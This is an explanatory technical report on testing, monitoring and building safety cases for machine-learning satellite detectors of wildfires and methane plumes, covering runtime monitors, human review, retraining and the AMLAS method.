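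In the American study, Vanunu and colleagues found that a more ordinary change, from day to night, left the standard GOES fire product detecting almost no fires. In 172 night images of Texas, this threshold-based product marked 13 pixels as fire and CatBoost marked 477, while VIIRS had detected fire in 4,409 of the corresponding grid cells. The coarse images explain many of the misses by both detectors, but they did contain usable signs of fire, since CatBoost made 691 detections in Arizona and Utah and the GOES product made only 26. Someone with the product's rules could trace each missed fire to the condition that rejected it, which makes a repair easier to plan, but being able to read the rules did not reveal the weakness.

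Readable rules have their clearest advantage over networks when a sensor ages. Schroeder's rule for fainter fires requires the channel 7 reading to be more than 1.8 times the channel 5 reading. If channel 7 loses 5% of its sensitivity, a pixel with a true ratio of 1.85 measures 1.76, and this rule rejects it. An engineer can calculate, without running a test, that the rule now excludes pixels with true ratios between 1.80 and about 1.89. For a network, developers would have to reduce channel 7 by 5% in a set of test images and count the answers that change. The remedy for both is to divide the channel 7 readings by 0.95 before the detector uses them.

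The causes of errors are usually easier to trace in a threshold algorithm than in a neural network, but how easy they are to correct depends on the measurements the rule uses. A wrong limit or a known calibration error is simple to fix. If a roof and a fire give the same readings, however, the developer needs another source of information, which may be easier to combine with those readings in a network.

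### A procedure before release

Developers can turn these experiments into a release test. They should set the acceptable miss and false-alarm rates for each step before they see any results.

1. List the regions, seasons, sensors, event types and event frequencies that the operating domain allows, and mark those with little training data.
2. Train without one whole region, then test on it, and repeat for other regions. Hold back the most recent year as well. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which draws on the WorldCereal crop-mapping project, recommends both.
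3. If the sensor is new, test the existing detector on its images before retraining. If no images exist yet, alter old ones to imitate its resolution, noise and wavelength bands. For an ageing sensor, reduce one channel at a time and add stripes or noise.
4. Report misses by event type and size, and false alarms by terrain and season.
5. Calculate the share of true alerts at the highest and lowest frequencies expected.
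6. Run a well-tuned threshold algorithm on the same images. If both detectors fail, the images are probably difficult. If only the network fails, its training is the more likely cause.
7. Where the network fails, add local labelled images in stages to find out how many would restore its performance. Otherwise, remove that condition from the operating domain.

Testing every region may be too expensive, so developers need a way to choose which ones to test. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) propose a distance between regions that takes account of geography and uses optimal transport, which measures how much work it would take to rearrange one dataset into another. In their experiments, models transferred less well between regions that were farther apart by this measure. The method can work without labels for the task, so a developer could use it to find the regions where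 a detector is most likely to fail and collect labels there first. Regions that are close by this measure still need testing, because similar landscapes may contain different kinds of factory.

If each region's test requires 59 fires detected without a miss, testing ten regions requires at least 590 fires. Even a good detector with a 90% chance of passing each regional test would pass all ten only about 35% of the time. If developers adjust the network after each failure and retest it on the same region, that region will no longer be unfamiliar after several rounds.

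Tests will also miss some shifts. Archives contain no images of conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a record heatwave, and simulated sensor damage covers only the faults that someone thought of. If the labels come from VIIRS, its errors over some landscapes can make a correct detector look wrong or a faulty one look right. Operators therefore also need ways to notice a shift while the detector is in use.

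After testing a detector on held-out regions, developers have good reason to train the final version on all their data, as UNEP does with MARS-S2L. The final version will probably work better in those regions, but the published scores were measured on an earlier version, and the regions can no longer be used to test performance in unfamiliar places. Keeping one or two regions permanently out of training preserves that test, but the detector may perform somewhat worse there.

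## Limiting errors in operation and keeping the evidence current

A detector that passes every test before release will still miss some fires and raise some false alarms in service. Engineers therefore add other protections so that a single error is less likely to harm anyone, an approach called defence in depth.

### Why checking alerts cannot recover a miss

Many protections examine only the alerts that the classifier raises. Such a check can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a fire that the classifier missed, because there is no alert to examine. It also adds misses of its own whenever it rejects a real fire:

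share of fires reported = share the classifier finds × share of real alerts the check accepts

If a network finds 96% of fires and a check accepts 98% of the real alerts, the service reports 94.1% of fires, so the check takes it below York's 95% requirement. Developers should therefore test the classifier and its checks together as well as separately.

Recovering a miss takes something that also looks at images without alerts, such as a second detector or a later satellite pass.

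| Protection | Errors it catches | Typical delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules applied to alerts | False alarms at known factories, outside the operating domain or in impossible places | Under a second | Rejects a real fire at a listed factory; the list goes out of date |
| Second detector on every image | Misses, if either detector can raise an alert; false alarms, if both must agree | Seconds | Both overlook the same faint fires or report the same roofs |
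| Later pass or second satellite | Brief false alarms, such as sunglint; fires that cloud hid or that were too small | Ten minutes to ten days | The fire spreads before the next image |
| Runtime monitor for unfamiliar images | Alerts from images unlike the training data | Under a second | Accepts errors on familiar-looking images; rejects images the classifier handles well |
| Human review of alerts | False alarms that a person can recognise | Minutes to days | A backlog builds up, or reviewers approve alerts out of habit |

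How long a second image takes to arrive depends on the satellites. A European weather satellite takes a new picture every ten minutes, so a fire service could wait for a second one before sending a crew. If York's eight satellites made 100 passes over Oregon a month, they would photograph a given place only about once every ten days. Requiring two passes to agree would then miss the three-hour limit for every fire. A later pass is still useful for finding fires that the first one missed, as long as the first alert goes out immediately.

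An alert service also cannot fail harmlessly, because a fire service that receives no alerts can't tell whether there are no fires or the detector has stopped working. Whenever a protection rejects an image, the alert service should therefore report the area as unobserved, not as free of fire.

### The case for trusting a simpler guard

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust the learned component as little as possible and rely mostly on simpler systems that guard it, some of them conventional software that engineers can assure to a high standard.

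Aerospace engineers already use a version of this idea called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), which describes a design for AI agents in engineering, explains that an unverified component stays in control while the system is well within safe limits. When the system approaches those limits, a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified component.

The approach helps a safety case because the main claim rests on a small program that a reviewer can read and perhaps prove correct. The network then needs less evidence, on the principle that confidence in a component should be proportionate to its contribution to risk. Retraining the network also leaves the evidence for the guard valid, as long as the guard does not depend on the network's weights.

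The guard is hard to write for a satellite classifier. An aircraft can measure its own height and speed, so a short rule can detect when it is near a limit. No comparable measurement shows whether a bright pixel in a satellite image is a fire or a hot roof, and a rule that could separate them reliably would make the neural network unnecessary. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) similarly see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for computer vision in general.

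The methane results illustrate the limits of using a weak rule to check a better network's alerts. At familiar sites, MARS-S2L and the threshold on the conventional methane map each found about 80% of plumes, with false positive rates of 6.8% and 71% respectively. If their errors were independent and an alert required both to agree, the false positive rate would fall only to 4.8%, while the detection rate would fall to 63%. The detection rate would probably fall less in practice, because both methods find strong plumes easily, but the rule would still remove few false alarms.

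Schroeder's rule would work even less well as a check on the York network, because it would miss any mistakes that the network had learned from the rule's own labels.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a guard for perception may itself need machine learning. They ask for AI-based checkers that differ from the main system and are demonstrably more reliable. This is demanding because showing the checker's reliability takes the same kind of labelled test data as showing the classifier's, and showing that the two fail independently takes more of it.

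Simple rules can still check facts about an alert that do not depend on recognising a fire. They can confirm that the coordinates lie under the satellite's track, that the place is on land and within the operating domain, and that every wavelength channel returned plausible readings. A rule could also flag any scene with an unusually large number of detections, which might have exposed the York network's false alarms over cities. It should flag these scenes without rejecting their alerts, because a severe outbreak of fires would trigger it too.

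The argument for simple guards is therefore strongest for errors in position, timing and equipment. Confidence in the main judgment, whether a fire is present, still has to come mostly from testing the classifier.

### The input monitor in the SMIRK braking system

A runtime monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data, which is meant to avoid the need for a rule about fires or pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the few complete published safety cases that rely on such a monitor. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows the same York method as the wildfire safety case.

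When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image. If the network reports a pedestrian, two protections check the report before the car brakes. A conventional rule engine rejects physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. The other protection is an autoencoder, a second neural network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor measures the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

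error = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Here *xᵢ* is one of the *n* values in the original image and *x′ᵢ* is the corresponding value in the copy. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

The monitor was meant to stop the car braking for cones, pyramids and other shapes that are not people. An independent team tested it on 158,066 simulated images of objects within 80 metres.

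| | Network alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | None set |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, and together they met every requirement. But the monitor increased misses 14-fold, adding about nine misses for each false detection it removed. Some of the false detections it removed may not have been dangerous. About half of the original 330 false detections involved children whom the network had found but outlined poorly, and braking for them would have been correct.

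All 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 involved men. The monitor had added only about 20 misses on the developers' own test data, so the problem appeared only in the independent test. These counts are of video frames, not people, and SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios in the system test. However, once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it from then on, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. A satellite service should instead reassess a fire on each pass, even if the monitor rejected it on the previous one.

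Borg and colleagues also got better results from their autoencoder monitor when they gave it only the area around the detected object instead of the whole image. With the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out a small unfamiliar object against a large familiar background. Even with the smaller area, it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so they turned it off below 10 metres. For satellite images, developers would probably need one monitor for the whole scene, to detect haze or a faulty sensor, and another for the area around each alert.

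### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One uses written rules to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within the operating domain. Another measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and level of detail, and rejects images with values that were rare in training. The third records the range of values inside the network when the network gave correct answers in training, and rejects an answer if the values fall outside that range.

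The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table shows how many errors remained after each monitor had rejected suspect images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that contained an error | Errors remaining, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 20.2% |
| Rules on position and angle | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Unusual image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
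| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% |

Using all three monitors halved the number of undetected errors, but they also rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have cut undetected errors to 12.0% of all images. Among the images that the monitors accepted, 17.7% still contained an error. The monitor of internal values was the most selective, since more than a third of its rejections were justified.

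This comparison is a little unfair to the position rules, which are meant to enforce the operating domain. It counts them as wrong whenever they reject an image that the network happened to get right, even if the aircraft was outside the permitted approach.

The monitors performed differently on deliberately damaged images. With the mildest level of random noise, the monitor of image properties let no errors through, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. With a medium level of one type of blur, it caught 16% of the errors. The monitor of internal values did worst under the heaviest noise, catching 6% of errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that the damage disturbs this monitor along with the network it monitors. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

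Thick smoke from a large wildfire can make an image unlike the training data, so a monitor that suppresses the detector's alerts in unfamiliar conditions could do so during the most serious fires. When it rejects an image, it should therefore trigger a warning and a check by other means, such as FIRMS or an aircraft. Rejecting nearly every image does make sense if the satellite's sensor has failed, because the operator then needs to know that the whole service is unreliable.

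### Human review of methane plumes and fires

The United Nations methane system relies mainly on people to catch false alarms. According to the software documentation for UNEP IMEO's *MARS-S2L*, all users should validate every positive result. At least two UNEP analysts do this before publication. The analysts can also mark an image as unusable because of cloud, smoke, snow or shadow, which separates images where no plume was found from images that could not be assessed.

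We can estimate the benefit of a second analyst by assuming that each analyst accepts 95% of real plumes and 10% of false ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. About 14% of the EMIT proposals that analysts checked in service were real.

| Reviewers who must accept | Real plumes kept | False plumes kept | Share of notices that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 86 | 14% |
| One | 13.3 | 8.6 | 61% |
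| Two | 12.6 | 0.9 | 94% |

Most of the networks' proposals are false. Two reviews filter out enough of them that most notices are true, but the reviews also reject one real plume in ten. Analysts can find plumes the networks missed only if they also search images without a proposal, which is how UN analysts found the 707 missed EMIT plumes.

Methane notices can wait for review. If a leak would otherwise continue for 30 days before a company repaired it, a day of review adds about 3% to the gas released. Fire damage grows much faster. A fire that spreads outward at a steady 500 metres an hour covers about 0.8 square kilometres after one hour and 3.1 after two. If one satellite pass produced 30 alerts and one analyst spent a minute on each, the last would wait half an hour, three times OroraTech's target for the whole process.

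Fire alerts should therefore go out immediately, marked as unreviewed, while an analyst examines the compressed image that York's design sends with each alert. The analyst can then confirm the alert or recall the crew. An infrastructure operator could likewise point a camera at a power line as soon as an alert arrives, but wait for confirmation before switching the line off.

Reviewers can also come to accept the classifier's proposals without really checking them. This risk probably increases as the classifier improves. An analyst who rejects most proposals has to look carefully at each one, but an analyst who sees 99 real fires for every false alarm may begin to approve them all. When nearly all proposals are false, the analyst may instead get into the habit of rejecting them and miss faint but real events.

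Operators can measure both habits by adding old cases with known answers to the queue, which the analyst must not be able to tell apart from the rest. If an analyst correctly rejects 59 known false alarms in a row, that supports a claim that they catch at least 95% of similar ones. Operators can also ask analysts to judge some images before seeing what the network marked, and compare those judgements with their usual ones.

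### Finding out about errors after release

Once a detector is in service, its operator often finds out late, or never, whether it was right. A crew sent to a false alarm can report it the same day. A missed fire is discovered only if somebody else reports it, and a small one that burns out in a remote forest may never be recorded. The operator therefore has much better information about false alarms than about misses, and complaints could fall either because the detector has improved or because it has stopped reporting fires.

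Ordinary equipment checks do not solve this problem. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use remain normal. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that operators often lack the true answers, so they watch for changes in the images and in the model's output instead.

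Such changes are only indirect evidence. Autumn alters the colour of a forest without necessarily causing errors, while a new type of factory roof may cause many false alarms without noticeably changing the average image. An operator should compare each month with the same month in earlier years and follow several indicators:

- the share of alerts that crews or analysts found to be false, by land type
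- the fires in the fire service's records that a satellite had a clear view of but the detector did not report
- the number of alerts per thousand tiles, and the distribution of the network's scores
- the brightness of each wavelength channel over places that change little, such as bare rock
- the share of images that the runtime monitor rejects
- how often the network disagrees with a threshold algorithm running on the same images
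- the time from satellite pass to delivered alert

The fire service's records are the most direct evidence of missed fires, but analysts have to match them with the satellite's passes and cloud cover. Checking a sample of images without alerts would also help, though analysts would have to examine a great many to find one missed fire.

A single failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the detector missed four of the 190 forest fires on record and four of the ten fires on industrial land. The overall miss rate is 4%, within York's limit, but the rate on industrial land is 40%. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation, such as a combination of weather and time of day, then combining the results, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the conditions are uncertain, the method divides the evidence between situations, so a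 missed fire with a 70% chance of having been under thin smoke counts as 0.7 of a miss in smoke and 0.3 in clear air.

The method's uncertainty score, which comes from subjective logic, also shows where more evidence is needed. In this example, it is about 0.01 for forest and 0.17 for industrial land. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles in road images and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. The operator still has to choose the situations well, because a weakness linked to a type of roof will not show up in a table organised by weather.

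### When to suspend the detector

Operators should decide in advance which results would make them suspend the detector, because deciding fairly is harder in the middle of a fire season. Some faults, such as a failed wavelength channel or wrong coordinates, justify immediate action because they make every later alert suspect.

A rise in false alarms is harder to interpret because some variation is due to chance. A detector can average up to about 41 false alarms a month, or about 1.4 a day, and usually stay within York's limit of 52. At that average, if false alarms occurred independently, six or more would occur in one day about once a year by chance, so it would be reasonable to start an investigation at six. In practice, false alarms cluster on hot afternoons, so the operator should adjust this threshold using records from earlier summers.

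Suspension itself causes misses, so the right comparison is with whatever service remains. If that is FIRMS, with its longer delays, a detector that has become somewhat worse may still be better than none. Operators can take smaller steps first:

1. Mark alerts from the affected land type or region as doubtful.
2. Require a person to confirm those alerts before a crew leaves.
3. Stop alerts for that land type or region, and tell the fire service that the detector no longer covers it.
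4. Stop all alerts if the operator cannot isolate the cause.

A suspended detector can keep running in shadow mode, processing new images and recording its answers but sending no alerts. The recorded answers help show whether the problem has passed, without exposing the fire service to more errors.

### How retraining differs from a software patch

Changing a threshold algorithm's limit affects only pixels whose values lie between the old limit and the new one, while retraining a network can change its answer for any image, including images unrelated to the fault the developers wanted to correct. After fine-tuning for the PRISMA satellite, for example, the methane network raised far fewer false alarms but also found ten fewer leaks.

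Overall scores can conceal such losses even when they improve. Consider a hypothetical test of two versions on the same 1,000 fires:

| | New version finds the fire | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds the fire** | 940 | 10 |
| **Old version misses it** | 30 | 20 |

An update could raise a classifier's detection rate from 95% to 97% yet miss ten fires that the old version found. If all ten were near gas terminals, the update could be unacceptable to the terminals' operator. Developers should therefore compare the versions case by case and look for a pattern among the new errors.

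Retraining also affects the protections. A monitor of the network's internal values is built for one set of weights, so developers have to rebuild it when the weights change. An autoencoder trained on the old data may reject the new types of image that developers added to improve the detector. Rules about coordinates or land boundaries need no change, which is another advantage of simple guards.

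### One update from fault to renewed safety case

Suppose the York network had gone into service over Oregon with cities in its operating domain, and that in August, crews reported 60 false alarms, 45 of them in cities. The operator would first limit the harm by requiring a person to confirm urban alerts and telling the fire service about the restriction. The restriction needs only conventional software and could take effect the same day.

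To find the cause, the developers would then run a threshold algorithm on the same images to see whether it made the same mistakes, and check whether the training labels marked hot roofs as fire. If the labels were wrong, adding more images labelled by the same rule would make the problem worse.

Next they would collect urban images with and without fires, from several cities and seasons, and have two people label them. They would reserve some cities for testing. After retraining the network, they would choose a new cutoff score and refit the runtime monitor.

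The new version has to be tested again on all five land types, not just cities, which takes at least 295 fires. The images from the original urban failure can help check whether the fault is gone, but the developers have worked on that fault, so the main evidence must come from images they have not seen.

The new version could then run in shadow mode for a month while the old one continued to send alerts. The satellite's computer would have to finish both calculations within the five seconds between images. If it could not, the developers could run the new version on the ground using downloaded images. If the new version raised 20 false alarms that month, and they were independent, the developers could be 95% confident that its long-run average was below about 29 a month. That is well within the limit, but the result would apply only to the season of the trial. Archive images would have to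 cover the other seasons. They would probably also have to provide most of the evidence about misses, since one month may not contain enough fires.

Software can enforce part of this process. Nirujan and colleagues describe release gates that automatically block an update if it fails a safety threshold or if its origin cannot be verified. A gate can confirm that the network found all 295 fires, but a person has to judge whether those fires are representative of fires in Oregon. Nirujan and colleagues also found that few of the 44 studies they reviewed evaluated such mechanisms in realistic operation.

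The developers can keep some of the original safety case and must replace the rest:

| Part of the safety case | What the update requires |
|---|---|
| Hazards and system requirements | Confirm that the fire service still uses the alerts in the same way |
| Operating domain | Restore cities only if the new version passes the urban tests |
| Training data | Add the new images and repeat the checks on labels, coverage and duplicates |
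| Test results and any proofs about the network | Repeat them, because the old ones describe different weights |
| Runtime monitor | Refit it, then test it together with the new network |
| Code for cutting tiles and calculating coordinates | Keep the evidence if the code is unchanged |
| Speed and memory tests | Repeat them on the satellite's hardware or a simulation of it |
| Record of performance in service | Start a new count for the new version |

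An independent reviewer should approve these changes before the new weights go into service. The operator could then load them onto one of the eight satellites and keep the old weights on board, so it could switch back quickly. For the first few weeks, people would continue to confirm urban alerts from that satellite. If the results matched those from shadow mode, the operator could update the other seven and lift the restriction on cities.

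## Assembling the safety case and having it assessed

An assessor given a detector's requirements, data records and test results still has to work out how they show that the detector is safe enough. The York team organised its evidence with AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it for a journal. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly components trained in advance on labelled examples.

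### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Question for the team | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system requirements must the component meet? | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the requirements allocated to it |
| 2. Requirements | What do they mean for a trained network? | Measurable limits; a check that they keep the original intent |
| 3. Data | Which images would teach and test this? | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log and a review of the data |
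| 4. Learning | Which network should go forward? | A chosen network; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Does it work on images its developers have not seen? | Independent test results, and proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still work on the real equipment? | A list of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration test results |

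Teams usually repeat some stages. After York's failures in cities, for example, the developers could return to stage 3 for more urban images or to stage 2 to narrow the operating domain.

Decisions in the scoping stage can also reduce the work in later stages. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues allows a less demanding requirement for the network if a conventional detector or a person can catch some of its errors. But the team must allow for the possibility that reviewers will trust the machine too readily.

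The 2025 version has 18 activities, one more than the 2021 version, because it expands the deployment stage. The team now records its assumptions about the equipment and then checks the real equipment against them. This matters for a satellite because its small computer may need a compressed version of the network. Paterson and colleagues give the example of software that stores the weights less precisely, which means the team must repeat the verification tests on the final hardware.

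Deployment can reveal a hazard that nobody listed in stage 1. While deploying an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, its developers found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and they had to reconsider their hazard analysis. A fire detector that marks only one corner of a long fire front could cause a similar problem.

### How claims, context, assumptions and evidence join

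At the end of each AMLAS stage, the team fills in a template for part of the argument. Together, the completed templates form the safety case, which York drew as a set of diagrams.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds 95% of fires". This claim means little until its context specifies what counts as a fire and which places and conditions are covered. Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects the two. Here, the rule could be that if a detector finds 95% of a fair sample of fires, it will find about 95% of the others.

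An assumption is a statement that a safety case relies on but does not support. York's main assumption is that the system requirements are right. In the safety case for the whole system, this would have to become a claim with its own evidence.

Templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. A team can fill every box in a template with a document that does not support the claim above it. For example, a team using AMLAS must justify that its data are "sufficient", but AMLAS does not specify how many images that takes.

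### A compact argument for the Oregon detector

The top claim is that the detector meets its allocated safety requirements over Oregon, within its stated operating domain. The table divides this claim into six narrower ones, and its last column shows what a threshold rule would need.

| Claim | Main evidence for the network | Needed for a threshold rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The limits on pixels and scenes keep the intent of the system requirements | Written reasons for each limit, reviewed by the fire service | Yes |
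| B. The images represent the operating domain and their labels are correct | Coverage table, label review, search for duplicates | Yes for test images; fewer images for setting the limits |
| C. The design suits the task | Development log, internal tests | Yes, but engineers can trace each rule to a requirement |
| D. The detector meets its limits on independent images | Verification tests, full-scene tests | Yes, along with code coverage |
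| E. It still meets them on the satellite | Tests on the flight computer with images from the flight camera | Yes |
| F. The operator will notice if it stops meeting them | Monitoring plan, rules for suspension | Yes, though retraining creates more to recheck |

Most of the argument would therefore be the same for either technique. The main difference is in claim C, because the network's developers can explain how they trained it but have to rely on claims B and D to show what it learned.

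The published York results give the following chain of reasoning about missed fires:

1. The service must identify 95% of the active wildfires that its instrument captures.
2. The network must therefore identify 95% of the fires that satisfy Schroeder's conditions.
3. In the simulated passes over Oregon, the network made 921 detections. Under the strictest count, the team rejected 96 of them and found seven missed fires.
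4. The network therefore found 825 of 832 real fires, or 99.2%. If the fires were independent, an assessor could be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 98.4%.
5. Images from the planned satellite will resemble those in the test, so the network will also find at least 95% of fires in service.

The fires were probably not independent, because one large wildfire can produce several detections. But even if the 832 fires were only as informative as 93 independent fires with one miss, they would still barely support the 95% requirement. The sample size is therefore not the main weakness of this part of the argument.

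### How to attack the argument

The urban images are counterexamples to claim D, so the top claim is false as long as the operating domain includes cities. Excluding cities would fix the claim about the network, but the service would still have to find 95% of wildfires in its whole area. Someone would have to change that requirement too, or find urban fires by other means.

An assessor can also question the evidence. In step 3, the team looked for missed fires by eye in the same Landsat images, so both the team and the network could have overlooked faint ones. If both had overlooked 37 fires that satisfy Schroeder's conditions, the network would have missed 44 of 869, or just over 5%. The team could test this by comparing the images with fire-service records.

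A third way to challenge the argument is to accept the evidence but question whether the claim follows from it. Step 5 is vulnerable to this because every image came from Landsat-8. The planned camera uses similar wavelength bands but has finer pixels, and no one had tested the network on its images. The test result could therefore be correct for Landsat-8 but poorly predict how the network would perform on the new satellite.

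The table lists the main objections to the York case and how far Hawkins and colleagues dealt with each.

| Objection | York's response | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers chose their own test images | Another organisation collected the verification images | Answered | |
| Fires cut by the edge of a tile may go unnoticed | Switched to smaller tiles and checked full scenes by eye | Mostly answered | Full scenes with independent labels |
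| A threshold rule made the labels | Checked the masks by eye and accepted a small level of error | Conceded | Blind review of every test label by two people |
| The labelled data cover one continent and one year | Stated this limitation and tested images from other regions | Conceded, partly answered | Labelled images from several Oregon fire seasons |
| The network fails in cities | Reported the failure and called for a stated limitation | Conceded | Exclude cities, or retrain and retest |
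| One image outside the cities also failed | Was still investigating the cause | Open | An explanation and a test of similar images |
| The test set is too small | Published no confidence calculation | Open | At least 59 fires per land type, and far more fire-free tiles |
| False alarms may exceed the limit | Counted 0, 27 or 96, depending on how strictly it judged | Open | Rules set in advance and a known test period |
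| Nobody has tested the satellite's own camera | Simulated the hardware with Landsat images | Open | Tests on the first images from orbit, before alerts begin |
| Misses may go unnoticed in service | Left operational changes to future work | Open | Regular comparison with fire-service records |

The camera objection should come first, because it affects every performance result in the case. The wrong labels affect the training and the 1,000-tile test, but not the simulated passes that the team checked by eye.

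York's design includes checks on the ground that compare the satellite's detections with other fire-detection sources. The monitoring objection is also more serious than it looks, because the time gaps that ruled out FIRMS as a reference for the simulated passes could undermine these checks too.

Some of these gaps exist across the field. *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) names the requirements and the sufficiency of the data as the hardest parts of assuring machine learning. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed precise safety metrics, the justification of data requirements and monitoring after release as open questions.

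### Recorded doubts and confirmation bias

Hawkins points out that a published argument is easier to challenge than an unexplained decision. But people who set out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

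The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

The Nimrod case did not involve machine learning, but developers of a learned classifier have more opportunities to favour a good result. They choose the images, labels, scoring method and cutoff, often after seeing how the network performs. Hawkins and colleagues used the scores from the 1,000-tile test to set the limits for what counted as a miss or a false alarm. That may have been reasonable, but an assessor should ask how the result changes with other limits. The team also published the urban failures in full,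 so its safety case was not just a collection of favourable results.

Assurance 2.0, an approach Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes doubts part of the safety case. Its users record each doubt, called a defeater, and attach it to the claim or reasoning it challenges. The developers must then refute it with evidence, change the case, or explain why they accept the remaining risk. They keep refuted doubts on record so later reviewers can check the answers.

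For the Oregon detector, an entry might read:

- **Claim:** The network finds at least 95% of fires that satisfy Schroeder's conditions.
- **Doubt:** The inspectors may have overlooked the same faint fires as the network.
- **Test:** Take 59 such fires at random from fire-service records, all within the operating domain and in clear view of the satellite.
- **Result that would answer the doubt:** The network found all 59.
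- **If it missed any:** Test more fires under a plan agreed in advance, or withdraw the claim.

A small fire that nobody reported would still be missing from these records, so the entry should keep that as a remaining doubt.

If the developers write all the recorded doubts, bias remains because they can choose ones that are easy to answer. An independent assessor should write a list of doubts before reading the developers' replies. The fire service should add its own, since its crews know about stubble burning, hot roofs and radio failures that a software team may not think of.

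Arguments by comparison need particular attention because, as Lee and colleagues observe, arguing that a system is "no worse than baseline" makes a safety argument rely more on statistical inference and less on deduction. York uses FIRMS as a benchmark in this way, so an assessor could record a doubt about whether the benchmark is suitable, to be addressed in the wider safety case.

### What standards and formal assessors ask for

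Assessors have no certification standard specifically for satellite alert classifiers, so they have to combine general safety standards with newer machine-learning guidance, much of which is not binding.

**IEC 61508** is the general international standard for safety functions that use electronics and software. The edition cited by the National Academies dates from 2010, and a revision was under way in 2025. An assessor who applies the standard asks for a hazard analysis, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and development methods appropriate to that level.

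A satellite fire detector by itself falls far short of these levels. For a safety function in frequent use, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A service that covered 100 fires a year and missed 5% of them would miss one every 1,752 hours on average, about 57 times the permitted rate. A pipeline or power company should therefore use satellite alerts alongside its certified protection systems, not in place of them.

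The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI for fault correction above SIL 1. Some people read this as a ban on all AI at those levels, but it doesn't cover recognising fires. Even so, the standard's usual methods leave the network's weights largely unassessed.

**ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024**, on AI in functional safety, classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety and by how well existing standards can cover the technology. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot certify a detector against it. ISO and IEC later drafted a technical specification, TS 22440, that would add requirements.

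**UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly requires a safety case. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and logical reasoning for each safety claim. UL's third edition, from 2023, extended the standard to self-driving trucks. The emphasis on argument suits a learned classifier, but a fire service would have to adapt the material on vehicles.

DO-178C, from 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software and requires both traceability and code coverage. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE drafted a companion for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still unpublished in mid-2025. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published detailed proposals on AI trustworthiness for comment. These documents indicate what an aviation assessor would ask about data and training, though none of them governs a fire-detection satellite.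 A supplier that claims to follow one of the drafts should name the version and date.

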